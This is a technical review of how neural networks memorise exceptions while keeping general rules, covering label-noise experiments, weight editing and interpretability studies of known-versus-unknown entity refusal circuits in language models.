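If a network labels a penguin photograph correctly 95% of the time when trained on that photograph, and 20% of the time when trained without it, the value is 0.75. Feldman suggests counting a label as memorised when the value exceeds a fixed level, such as 0.5.

Suppose a dataset of n examples contains one photograph of a penguin seen from behind. Memorising its label should noticeably improve accuracy on future examples if such views make up about 1/n of all cases, but adds almost nothing if they are far rarer. One example isn't enough to determine which is true, so to get the improvement, a learner must also memorise some examples that don't help, including some with wrong labels. But if a mislabelled cat looks like hundreds of correctly labelled ones, the learner can infer the right label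 from those, and memorising the wrong one may reduce accuracy.

Feldman considers 50,000 kinds of case whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. In a sample of 50,000, about 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. Failing to fit one of these examples adds at least 0.47/n to the learner's expected error, where n is the sample size, so fitting none of them adds about 7 percentage points.

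The proof assumes that the learner can't predict these labels from the rest of the data, and its extension to realistic inputs assumes that learning one example helps with others of its kind. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far such results apply to typical datasets. They do have some experimental support. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) found that networks memorise training examples that significantly improve accuracy on visually similar test examples. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare cases can also help a network handle new combinations of them.

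Irregular verbs fit Feldman's definition of memorisation to different degrees. A network that never trained on "went" would almost certainly produce "goed", so "went" counts as memorised. A network that never trained on "sang" might still infer it from "rang", in which case "sang" would not count. But the definition compares only outputs, so it can't show whether the network overrides the regular rule with a dedicated feature or a distributed representation.

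### The Rules-and-Facts model

Feldman's argument explains why a learner should memorise exceptions but not whether doing so damages the rule. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, calculate this for artificial data. Each input x is a random point in d dimensions. With probability 1 − ε, its label follows a rule:

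y = sign(w⋆ · x)

With probability ε, the label is a coin flip, which represents an arbitrary fact. Half of these labels agree with the rule by chance, so only ε/2 of all labels contradict it. The learner doesn't know w⋆ or which labels are facts. Farné and colleagues measure the share of new inputs on which the learner gets the rule wrong and the share of training facts it fails to recall.

A linear learner has only one weight vector for both the rule and the facts. If that vector equals w⋆, the learner makes no errors on new inputs but gets half the facts wrong. To fit a fact, it has to shift its weights toward that fact's input or away from it, depending on the label. One shift hardly affects how well the learner follows the rule, but the shifts add up. For a rough estimate, suppose that 10% of labels are facts, there are 2.2 training examples per dimension, and the learner starts at w⋆.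 It then shifts its weights once for each fact, moving that fact's score by the size of a typical score. Together, these shifts turn the weight vector about 25° away from w⋆. The learner then misclassifies 14% of new inputs and still gets about 18% of the facts wrong.

A kernel method avoids much of this conflict. It makes predictions from an input's similarity to each training example. Let ρ be the normalised dot product of two inputs, which is about 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. A simple kernel is

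K(ρ) = μ₁²ρ + μ⋆²ρ²

In 10,000 dimensions, ρ for two unrelated inputs is typically about 0.01 in size, so its square is about 0.0001. The second term is therefore negligible except when a training example appears again, in which case it equals μ⋆². This term, which μ⋆ controls, lets the learner memorise a fact by correcting its answer on one example with almost no effect on others. The first term, which μ₁ controls, captures the rule by adding up many weak similarities. For these artificial data, a broad class of more complicated kernels also depends only on μ₁ and μ⋆.

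Any kernel in this class with μ⋆ above zero can recall every fact if the learner applies almost no regularisation, which is a penalty on large weights. How well it also learns the rule depends on the ratio of the two parameters. For kernel ridge regression, which minimises squared error, the best ratio is

μ₁/μ⋆ = 1/√(π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1)

The best ratio is 1.03 when 10% of labels are facts and 0.83 when 20% are, so the method needs relatively more capacity for memorising when there are more facts. At the best ratio, it recalls every fact and reaches its lowest error on new inputs. With 10% facts and 2.2 examples per dimension, that error is 20.8%, compared with 20.1% for the best possible method. At a higher ratio, it can reach 20.8% only with a penalty that makes it forget some facts. At a lower ratio, it recalls the facts but learns the rule less well.

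With the hinge loss, which support vector machines use, however, no ratio gives both perfect recall and the lowest error on new inputs. As data accumulate, quadrupling the number of examples only halves the error of kernel ridge regression, but would cut the best possible method's error to a quarter. Farné and colleagues don't know whether any neural network can match that faster rate and still recall the facts.

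They also tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The rule was telling cats from dogs, and the facts were cars with random labels. Fixed kernels showed a similar trade-off, but two kernels with the same μ₁ and μ⋆ no longer gave the same results, so those two numbers are not enough to predict a kernel's results on real images.

In one experiment, trained features made it easier than random ones to fit both a rule and its exceptions. Farné and colleagues trained convolutional networks on 6,144 images, of which 1,228 were randomly labelled cars. They then froze each network's features and fitted a new linear readout with different amounts of regularisation. With random features, the readout that was best at telling cats from dogs failed to reproduce the labels of a substantial fraction of the cars. With the features of a trained four-layer network, the best readout reproduced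 all of them. They caution that this doesn't explain how training produces such features or show that depth alone is responsible. The cars also look nothing like cats or dogs, which probably makes them easier to separate than a mislabelled cat would be.

A large network may not have interpretable features for its exceptions, even though rules and exceptions are separable in these models. In the kernel formula, every memorised example has its own coefficient, which looks like a dedicated override. But many of these kernels also describe an extremely wide network with a layer of fixed random units. In that network, the correction for a single fact is made up of small contributions from units throughout the layer, which also carry the rule. The two descriptions make identical predictions, so an override can have its own coefficient in the formula and still be distributed across the network's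 units. Networks trained on deliberately corrupted labels allow a more direct check, because the experimenter knows which examples are exceptions and can ablate the units.

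## Experiments that plant exceptions in training data

Irregular verbs in a trained language model are hard to study because researchers seldom know how often the model saw each one or whether it could have inferred the form from similar verbs. Experimenters can control both by planting the exceptions themselves. They choose a task with a known rule, such as addition, replace some of the correct training answers with wrong ones, and train a network until it reproduces the wrong answers too. If the network's activations for these exceptions still favour the correct answer over the planted one, the signal for the general rule has persisted.

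A network can match some planted answers without having memorised any. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, correct for this in experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Suppose each planted label is a random choice from the N − 1 wrong classes, and the network ignores the planted labels and classifies a fraction a of the images correctly. It then matches a planted label by chance at a rate of

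(1 − a) / (N − 1)

With ten digits, a network with 10% accuracy matches 10% of the planted labels, and one with 99% accuracy matches about 0.1%.

### Separate neurons for the rule and the exceptions

The best evidence for dedicated units comes from modular addition, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock. With a modulus of 97, 60 + 50 is 13. In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons on half of the 9,409 possible pairs. They assigned random answers to 35% of the training pairs, creating about 1,650 exceptions. The network learned nearly all of these exceptions and still got nearly all new pairs right.

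Researchers know how such a network can add. Each neuron's weights rise and fall like a wave as the input number increases, and each neuron has its own frequency. Together, the neurons give a candidate answer q the score

score(q) ≈ (1/N) Σ cos(2πσₖ(m + n − q)/97)

where N is the number of neurons and σₖ is the frequency of neuron k. If q is the correct sum, every cosine equals 1, so the score is 1. For any other q, the cosines have different signs and largely cancel.

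A neuron that serves the rule should therefore have periodic weights. Doshi and colleagues measure this with the inverse participation ratio. If a weight vector has shares s₁, s₂, … of its squared strength at the different frequencies, the ratio is

IPR = s₁² + s₂² + …

A vector with a single frequency scores 1, and one spread evenly over 97 frequencies scores about 0.01. The trained network had two distinct groups of neurons, one with high scores and one with low scores.

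Doshi and colleagues then removed neurons one at a time. Removing the least periodic neurons first steadily lowered accuracy on the planted answers, while accuracy on ordinary training pairs and new pairs stayed high. When they started with the most periodic, the network stopped following the rule but still gave the planted answers. The six-step test described earlier predicts this pattern for a dedicated override. Nothing in the periodic neurons distinguishes a corrupted pair from any other, so they presumably still compute its true sum.

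The low-scoring neurons are dedicated to exceptions in general rather than to particular ones. There were at least three times as many planted answers as neurons, so each memorising neuron must have helped with several unrelated exceptions. A researcher would probably not find a neuron dedicated to one particular wrong sum.

The memorising neurons also depended on how the network was trained. With strong weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step, nearly all the neurons became periodic. The network scored 100% on new pairs but about 65% on its training answers, because it gave the true sums even for pairs whose training answers were wrong. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, had a similar effect. Batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's output, left the non-periodic neurons in place but weakened their output.

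### Mixed neurons in the same task

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found a much less clear division in a very similar task. They used a modulus of 113, up to 4,097 hidden neurons, and wrong answers for up to 80% of the training pairs. Their main networks used ReLU, while Doshi and colleagues' networks squared each neuron's input.

Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights, rather than removing whole neurons. The filtered network answered almost every new pair correctly, even when 80% of the training answers had been wrong and the unfiltered network's answers were heavily corrupted. The discarded parts, run as a separate network, reproduced many of the planted answers but performed poorly on new pairs. A single neuron could therefore contain a periodic part used for the rule and an irregular part used for the exceptions.

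Removing whole neurons improved accuracy much less than filtering did. Liu and Lu ranked the neurons by periodicity, or by the largest effect each could have on the output, and kept the subset that did best on held-out pairs. Filtering this subset also worked less well than filtering the whole network, so the removed neurons must have held part of the rule. In wide enough networks, Liu and Lu could still find one group of neurons that did best on the rule and a separate group that reproduced the planted answers. Finding two such groups therefore does not show that the network stores the rule and the planted answers in entirely separate neurons.

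Because ReLU is nonlinear, the outputs of the two partial networks produced by filtering don't add up to the output of the original. Filtering also relies on knowing that frequencies matter in this task, and nobody knows the equivalent for birds or verbs. In a transformer trained on modular addition, filtering only partly separated the planted answers from the rest of the task. Keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in the output weights lowered accuracy on the planted answers from 100% to 36.8% and raised it on new pairs from 76.8% to 87.8%.

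### Exceptions that depend on the rule

Language models can also build exceptions on top of the general computation. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on two tasks and made 5% of the training answers wrong. One task was four-digit addition, with 40,000 training sums, 2,000 of which had answers that were wrong in every digit. The other used questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" To answer by reasoning, the model must first identify Adam's mentor, Drew (called the bridge entity), and then recall that Drew has a crush on Helen.

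The models learned the rule first. By step 4,000, the addition model gave the true answer to nearly all the corrupted sums, although it had been trained only on wrong answers to them. The planted answers began to replace the true ones after step 5,000. The two-hop model went through the same stages but never reached full accuracy on the true answers to corrupted questions.

The true answers remained detectable inside the models after they had memorised the wrong ones. Du and colleagues applied the addition model's final readout to earlier layers, a technique known as the logit lens, and recorded the top-scoring first digit. One layer before the end, this was the true digit for about 50% of corrupted sums and the planted digit for about 10%. After the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%. Some signal for the true digit may have remained after the last layer, because the test recorded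 only the top-scoring digit. In the two-hop model, a linear probe on a middle layer recovered the true person for over 30% of corrupted questions, compared with 5% by chance.

When the prompt included the first digit of a corrupted sum's true answer, the addition model completed the rest almost perfectly, which is further evidence of persistence.

Du and colleagues then tested whether the memorised answers depended on the general computation. In the two-hop task, a model could link a corrupted question directly to its planted answer without working out who Adam's mentor is. The researchers used iterative nullspace projection to erase the bridge entity from one layer at a time. This substantially reduced the probability of the planted answers, especially at layer 2, though it harmed correct answers on new questions more.

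Each control for this experiment removed only one direction, either a random one or the average bridge vector. A classifier that distinguishes 20 possible bridge entities can use up to 20 directions, so the erasure may have removed much more of the activation than the controls did. A control that removed as many random directions as the erasure did would make the result more convincing.

The researchers also traced which connections between components mattered for each kind of answer. Most of the connections that mattered for general answers also mattered for memorised ones. This fits the idea that memorisation builds on the rule, but in the addition model a very large share of all connections mattered for memorised answers, so considerable overlap was likely anyway.

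The override is clearer in individual neurons. The model had memorised 3536 + 4028 = 6108 (the correct answer is 7564). Before memorisation, the neuron that mattered most for this example was strongly active for sums from 2,000 to 4,000 and from 7,000 to 9,000. Afterwards it kept roughly this pattern, but its activation on 3536 + 4028 had fallen from 2.07 to 0.18. Other examples showed similar isolated drops in otherwise regular patterns.

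Du and colleagues tested whether such changes produced the planted answers by replacing the final model's feed-forward activations with those from before memorisation. In the higher layers, this largely removed the memorised answers but had little effect on new sums. The changes that overrode the rule could therefore be separated from the rule itself, although they were made to neurons that the model also used to apply the rule.

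The evidence against a look-up table is weaker. Du and colleagues blocked important attention heads and found that this usually harmed memorised answers less than general ones. A table that needed an exact match on every digit should have failed completely. But only 2,000 of the 16 million possible pairs were exceptions, so a partial match would often be enough to identify one. A look-up mechanism that tolerates missing digits could therefore produce the same result.

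### Image classifiers

In image classifiers, memorised examples depend on relatively few units, but these are scattered through the network. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) mislabelled 10% of the pictures in three datasets. For individual pictures in CIFAR-10, they searched for the channels (groups of units that apply one filter across the image) whose removal would change the network's answer. On average, they had to remove 5.1 channels for a mislabelled picture and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. The channels were spread over several layers, which were similar for both kinds of picture.

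Even if only a few channels are critical to a planted answer, they may not be dedicated to it. If the general signal persists and favours the true answer, the planted answer may win by only a small margin, and removing a few shared channels could be enough to change the result. Maini and colleagues also counted any change of answer, not just a return to the true class. However, removing the channels critical to a mislabelled picture reduced accuracy on other pictures less, as one would expect if those channels were more specialised.

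Maini and colleagues also designed a training method, example-tied dropout, that forces the separation. Some neurons are always active, and each training picture has a small set of additional neurons that are active only when the network trains on that picture. After training, the researchers switched off all the additional neurons.

| Dataset | Planted labels reproduced | Accuracy on other training pictures | Accuracy on new pictures |
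|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |

Based on the accuracies on new pictures, the permanently active neurons would produce the planted labels about 0.1%, 1.2% and 1.9% of the time by chance if they had learned nothing about them. The observed rates are close to these, so almost all the memorisation was in the additional neurons. This shows that a network can keep exceptions in separate neurons without losing the rule, but not that it does so under ordinary training.

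### Directions in the weights

Another way to separate rules from exceptions is to look for directions in a network's weights instead of individual neurons. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) uses the curvature of the loss, or how sharply the loss bends as the weights move in a given direction.

The method averages curvature over many examples. If a direction that serves the rule has a curvature of 1 on each of 1,000 examples, its average curvature is 1. A direction that matters for just one memorised example might have a curvature of 100 on that example and 0 on the rest, for an average of 0.1. Directions that serve single exceptions are therefore nearly flat on average, even though each is sharply curved on its own example.

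Merullo and colleagues write a weight matrix as a sum of pieces:

W = Σ cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ

The vectors vⱼ are the main directions of the activations entering the matrix, and the uᵢ are the main directions of the gradients at its output. The average curvature of a piece is approximately λᵢμⱼ, where λᵢ and μⱼ measure how strong uᵢ and vⱼ are in the data. The researchers keep the pieces with the highest curvature and delete the rest. They don't need a list of memorised examples to compute the pieces, although they used one to choose which layers to edit.

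They tested the method on an image transformer trained on ImageNet with 10% of the labels wrong. The model reproduced 81.6% of the planted labels before the edit and 3.5% after it. The edited model gave the true labels for 66.5% of those pictures, up from 10.5% before the edit and close to its 71.7% accuracy on new pictures. The model had never seen the true labels of these pictures in training, so the general computation must still have been available for most of them. A simpler edit, which kept only the strongest components of the same matrices, removed as many planted labels but recovered only 58.9% of the true ones.

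However, the deleted directions contained more than exceptions. In the language model OLMo-2 7B, a similar edit cut exact recitation of memorised training passages from 99.9% to 3.4%. The model kept 95–106% of its original performance on logical reasoning tests, but only 74–86% on recalling facts and 66–74% on arithmetic. In one word problem, the edited model gave the same reasoning as before but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Factual recall fell most for rare relations. Accuracy on companies and their chief executives fell by 78%, while accuracy on some common relations hardly changed. Flat directions may therefore contain whatever the model uses rarely or must get exactly right, whether or not it is an exception to a rule.

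### Learning the rule before or after the exceptions

The order of learning could affect where a network stores its exceptions. A network that has already learned the rule can fit an exception by adjusting existing units, as Du and colleagues' models did. In modular addition, networks often fit the training examples long before they get new ones right, a delay called grokking. The units that store exceptions may therefore develop before the network learns the rule.

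Liu and Lu found that their networks learned planted exceptions slightly faster than ordinary examples at the very start of training. They attribute this to using the whole training set for every update. Because there were fewer exceptions, each update could reduce the error on each of them by more. With small batches, the exceptions differ between updates, which weakens the effect.

They report the same order for MNIST, but their MNIST figures show no memorisation. After one pass through the data with 5% of labels wrong, their network matched 10.9% of the planted labels and 2.9% of the ordinary ones. A network that is right on 2.9% of pictures would match (1 − 0.029)/9, or 10.8%, of the planted labels by chance. After the second pass, the network matched 46.3% of the ordinary labels and 6.5% of the planted ones, compared with 6.0% expected by chance. Chance can't explain the result in modular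 addition, where a random match occurs less than 1% of the time.

Exceptions and ordinary examples also compete during training. In Maini and colleagues' networks, the mislabelled tenth of the pictures contributed about as much to the gradients as all the others combined. For most of the time that the network was learning the wrong labels, the two contributions pointed in nearly opposite directions in every layer. This resembles the conflict in Farné and colleagues' linear learner, where each arbitrary fact pulls the weights away from the rule. But the result is for whole layers, so individual neurons within a layer might still specialise.

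Two studies suggest that exceptions use more varied directions than ordinary examples and that training can selectively suppress them. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) reports that in an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the gradients of mislabelled pictures were spread over more directions than those of correctly labelled ones for much of training. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tested a penalty that discourages memorisation in an ImageNet model with 10% of labels wrong. The penalty lowered accuracy on the wrong labels, while accuracy on the intact ones stayed high.

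A general representation of a category may not persist if training continues for long enough. In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial language in which any word of category M could precede any word of category N. They tested the models on made-up words, including one whose embedding was the exact average of the M words' embeddings. Early in training, the models predicted an N word after this average word. In the largest model, that prediction had largely disappeared after 500,000 steps, although the model still usually predicted N words after real M words. The model had replaced an embedding region for the whole category with knowledge about individual words.

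Wang and colleagues trained without weight decay, on data that contained no exceptions contradicting the rule. They went through the data about 4,000 times, compared with about 600 for Du and colleagues' addition model. Wang and colleagues' result shows that memorising individual items can erode a general representation, but not how often this happens with real exceptions.

Language models start memorising early in ordinary training. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied passages that Pythia models had learned word for word. By step 10,000, Pythia-1B already predicted more than 80% of the tokens in these passages, at about the time its grasp of basic grammar first levelled off. Other training examples continually interfered with passages that occurred more than five times in the training data,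 so the model needed the repetitions to retain them. They interfered much less with memorised passages that occurred five times or fewer.

Eichin and colleagues also erased the memorised passages by setting a tiny share of the model's parameters to zero, with little effect on other text. In models with up to a billion parameters, disabling a single attention head was enough. Dedicated units would explain this result, but so would a shared component that helps to recall any passage. Memorised passages also don't necessarily break a rule, and the researchers say it is still unknown whether their findings apply to wrong labels.

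### Why the studies disagree

The planted-exception studies largely agree that the general signal persists. They disagree about whether the override has units of its own.

| Study | Network | Wrong labels | What the researchers changed | Override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doshi and colleagues | one hidden layer, squared activation | 35% | whole neurons | mostly in separate neurons |
| Liu and Lu | one hidden layer, mainly ReLU | up to 80% | neurons, or frequencies within them | separate frequencies, mixed neurons |
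| Du and colleagues | transformers with 4 or 8 layers | 5% | activations, attention heads, bridge entity | small changes to shared neurons |
| Maini and colleagues | deep image classifiers | 10% | channels | few channels, across many layers |
| Merullo and colleagues | 12-layer image transformer | 10% | directions in the weights | flat directions, also used for other tasks in language models |

Depth is probably part of the explanation. In a network with one hidden layer, the hidden neurons work in parallel, and the sum appears only at the output. A memorising neuron can't use the answer that the periodic neurons compute, so it can override the rule only by outweighing the rule's contribution to the output. In a deeper network, early layers can compute the true answer or the bridge entity, and later layers can use it to produce the planted answer. The network that Doshi and colleagues pruned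 therefore lacks the dependence that Du and colleagues found.

The results also depend on the unit being examined. Liu and Lu's networks look well separated by frequency but poorly separated by neuron. Du and colleagues found no separate memorising neurons, but they could still remove the override by restoring earlier activations. In these studies, "distributed" often means only that the override does not line up with individual neurons. It might still have its own direction in activation space, but none of the experiments searched for one in the way the six-step test requires.

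The share of wrong labels is a weaker explanation. Doshi and colleagues planted about 1,650 exceptions and Du and colleagues planted 2,000, but Du and colleagues used far more ordinary examples to teach the rule. A network with more evidence for the rule might learn it earlier and then adapt it. However, Du and colleagues saw similar results with 2% and 10% of labels wrong, though they did not test shares near 35%.

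Doshi and colleagues found that regularisation can determine whether there is an override at all. It may also affect how cleanly the override separates. Merullo and colleagues report that image models trained with more weight decay usually showed a sharper division between directions for memorised and ordinary pictures. Liu and Lu used some weight decay, while the network that Doshi and colleagues pruned had none, so this difference alone would not lead us to expect more mixed neurons in Liu and Lu's network. The two networks also differed in activation function, width and length of training.

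The order of learning can't be the whole explanation either. Liu and Lu's networks, like those in other grokking experiments, fitted their training answers long before they did well on new pairs, yet their neurons were mixed. Varying only depth, with the same task, noise and regularisation, would be more informative than further comparisons between these studies.

### Random errors and natural families

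Planted errors are random, unlike most natural exceptions. Knowing that 3536 + 4028 has the planted answer 6108 doesn't help with any other corrupted sum. Verbs such as "sing" and "ring" could share a feature because their past tenses follow the same pattern. Random labels are therefore a poor test of whether a network learns features for families of exceptions.

Baygorrea and Gomes also planted errors with partial structure, using pair-flip noise, which changes a label to the next class, so that a mislabelled 3 is always labelled 4. The wrong label is predictable, but nothing in the picture shows which 3s are mislabelled. By contrast, the sound of the verb "sing" gives a clue both that it may be irregular and what its past tense may be.

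Even this partial structure affected training. Baygorrea and Gomes tracked a measure of complexity that is high when a network's predictions fall between an even spread over the classes and certainty. With random wrong labels, it peaked before memorisation began if at most 40% of the labels were wrong. With pair-flip noise, it peaked within the first two passes through the data.

When every training label was replaced with a random wrong one, accuracy on new digits fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. The network had learned to recognise each digit and avoid its true label, so a network can learn a rule even from random errors if there are enough of them.

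Maini and colleagues found some evidence that natural exceptions rely on the same neurons as planted ones. When they switched off the picture-specific neurons in their specially trained networks, the networks misclassified some pictures whose labels the researchers had not changed. Most of these pictures were unusual or ambiguous, or had been mislabelled in the original dataset.

They also studied unusual pictures in networks trained without planted errors. They reset one layer at a time and retrained it only on typical pictures. Whichever layer they reset, the network still classified the unusual pictures correctly. The other layers may have stored enough information about the unusual pictures, or the retrained layer may have learned features from typical pictures that also worked for the unusual ones. The second explanation would not apply to a mislabelled cat, because features learned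 from typical cats do not help the network give it the wrong label.

Experimenters could plant families of exceptions instead. In modular addition, they could add one to the answer whenever the first number is a multiple of ten, and leave some of those pairs out of training. If the network also added one for the omitted pairs, it would have learned the rule behind the exceptions. Ablations could then test whether that rule has its own direction.

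## Defaults and overrides in language models

Ordinary training can also give a language model a default with many exceptions. For example, a chat assistant should say that it can't answer questions about obscure people, but answer those about famous people. Interpretability researchers have traced how several models make this distinction, and their results include the clearest natural example of an override. They know much less about how models handle exceptions such as flightless birds, irregular verbs and idioms.

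### The "can't answer" default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A language model without chat training continues the text it is given. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat format. The name is obscure, and the model guessed "Pickleball". When they asked the same thing as a question in a chat, its reply contained an apology but no sport.

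To trace the difference, the researchers used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents (called "features" in the paper). A cross-layer transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but its latents predict the outputs of the model's feed-forward blocks instead of reconstructing activations. For each prompt, the researchers drew a graph of how strongly the active latents promote or inhibit one another and the answer. The graph describes the transcoder, so they tested its main links by changing activations in the model itself.

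In the chat about Batkin, a group of "can't answer" latents promotes the apology. Latents that are active on almost any chat prompt activate this group directly, which makes declining to answer the default. "Unknown name" latents activate it further. Latents for sport promote the name of a sport, but not strongly enough to outweigh the apology. When the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, latents related to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" latents, which inhibit the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball".

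A formula with invented numbers shows how the parts fit together:

c = max(0, 1 + u − 2k)

Here c is the strength of the "can't answer" signal, 1 is the constant input from the chat format, u is the "unknown name" signal and k is the "known entity" signal. For Batkin, u = 1 and k = 0, so c = 2. For Jordan, u = 0 and k = 1, so c = 0. The constant input is still present for Jordan, but the "can't answer" signal it normally produces is gone. In the small network with penguins at (1, 1), by contrast, the bird signal stays at full strength and the penguin signal outweighs it only at the output. In the real model, the "can't answer" latents were inactive or more weakly active on the Jordan prompt.

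The interventions mostly fit this account. When Lindsey and colleagues turned up the "known answer" and "known entity" latents on the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they turned down the "known answer" latents on the Jordan prompt, it sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". However, turning up the "unknown name" latents did not make the model decline to answer about Jordan. The formula also gives c = 0 here, but only because of the weights chosen for it. The researchers had to push latents far beyond their normal activations to get clear effects, which they take as a sign that the circuit is only part of the mechanism.

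The circuit also explains some hallucinations, or made-up answers. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. Asked about Josh Batson, a lesser-known researcher, it declined. Several of the "known" latents were weakly active for Karpathy, and inhibiting them strongly enough led the model to decline. In the formula, k = 0.6 is already enough to reduce c to 0. The override therefore seems to depend on whether the name is familiar, even when the model can't supply the requested fact. It covers a broad class of cases, including some in which the model should have declined by default.

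All of this evidence comes from a few prompts on which the method worked well. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. An inactive "can't answer" latent also doesn't prove that the signal is missing, because of feature absorption. A probe trained on unfamiliar names and tested on famous ones would be a better check.

### Known and unknown entities in Gemma

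Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found related latents in Gemma 2. They asked the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. For each latent in the Gemma Scope dictionaries, they computed

separation = share of known entities on which it is active − share of unknown entities on which it is active

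They reversed the subtraction to find latents for unknown entities, then ranked each latent by its lowest score across the four entity types. The top-ranked "known" latent was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the top-ranked "unknown" latent was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

This ranking favours general latents by design. A latent for Michael Jordan alone would be active on one player and no films, so it would score close to zero. The search shows that a general latent exists, but it could not have found separate latents for individual entities.

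Ferrando and colleagues tested the latents on 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the "unknown" direction to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B made it refuse almost every time, while adding the "known" direction reduced refusals slightly. In one example, the "known" direction led the model to make up an answer about a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown. The added vectors were about twice as long as the activations, which is enough to disrupt a model in other ways. However, the researchers also tested random latents at the same strength.

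Their ablation is better evidence that the model uses the "unknown" direction. They changed every weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

W_new = W − W d dᵀ

where d is the direction, with length 1. After this change, no component could write along d, and the model refused far less often. Refusals in Gemma 2 2B therefore depend on an active "unknown" signal, not just on the absence of a "known" one. This is compatible with the circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the "unknown name" latents seem to come on for any name unless something suppresses them.

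The "unknown" direction affects more than refusal. Some attention heads in later layers copy facts about an entity to the position where the model answers, and they attend more to known entities than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" direction reduced this attention even for known entities. It may therefore both encourage refusal and impede recall, whereas the six-step test requires an override with few other effects. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

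In Claude 3.5 Haiku, latents related to Michael Jordan feed into the "known entity" group, which suppresses the default. This is evidence of an override for a very broad class of exceptions, not for Jordan in particular. Similarly, in the modular addition networks that Doshi and colleagues studied, each memorising neuron helped with many planted answers. By analogy, a model might have a feature for flightless birds but no separate override for penguins.

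### A model that answers by default

Other models may have the opposite default. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B. The model refused 147 of them, all about events after its training data ended. It refused none of the 153 questions about obscure earlier facts, although it got about two-thirds of them wrong. Kazei also searched a dictionary of 32,768 latents and found several associated with refusal but none that marked made-up answers in general. Kazei concludes that this model answers by default and refuses only as an exception, and suggests that the default depends on the training a model receives after it has learned to predict text.

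The missing latent is weak evidence, as Kazei acknowledges, because the dictionary explained only about half the variance in these activations. The pattern of refusals is more informative, but a model would produce the same pattern if it had a default refusal signal that almost any familiar-looking question suppressed.

Kazei also shows that steering results can easily mislead. Adding the direction of refusal latent 2191 to the model's activations on questions it had answered wrongly made all 30 replies begin like a refusal, typically with "As", but only about a third went on to refuse. Forcing the model to start with the same words, without changing its activations, led to refusals about as often. The direction therefore controls how the reply opens, and what follows depends on the text already written. Ferrando and colleagues counted refusals by searching for typical phrases, so their experiments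 would benefit from the same comparison.

Pushing in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers and left correct answers almost unchanged. Three directions, from a probe, a latent and direct optimisation, had much the same effect on the opening, although they were 50–81° apart. So the fact that a direction works doesn't show that the unedited model uses it.

Kazei's results were more encouraging in Gemma 2 2B. Adding vectors no longer than the activations, in a direction found by a probe, turned 30–40% of wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3–20% for random directions. This partly supports the earlier finding in Gemma without relying on a learned dictionary.

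### When the prompt contradicts a stored fact

A prompt can create an exception to something a model has learned. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini et al., 2025) uses prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". A model can copy "Italy" or give the answer it learned, "France". Either answer could be the default, because language models also have a strong general tendency to repeat text from the prompt.

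The researchers studied entropy neurons, which change how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next words but have little effect on the ranking of those words. If these neurons suppress copying from the prompt, ablating them should make the model follow the prompt more often. To test this in Phi-1.5, the researchers replaced the activations of 12 entropy neurons in the last layer with average values. For comparison, they did the same to 100 random sets of 12 other neurons.

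| Answer before ablation | Changed to the prompt's answer | Same change with random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Stored fact | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Neither the stored fact nor the prompt's answer | 2.5% | 0.3% |

Ablating the entropy neurons changed the source of the answer more often than ablating almost any random set of neurons did. But 99.5% of the answers that matched a stored fact stayed the same. The entropy neurons may help regulate copying, but something else must account for nearly all the cases where Phi-1.5 answers with a stored fact instead of copying from the prompt.

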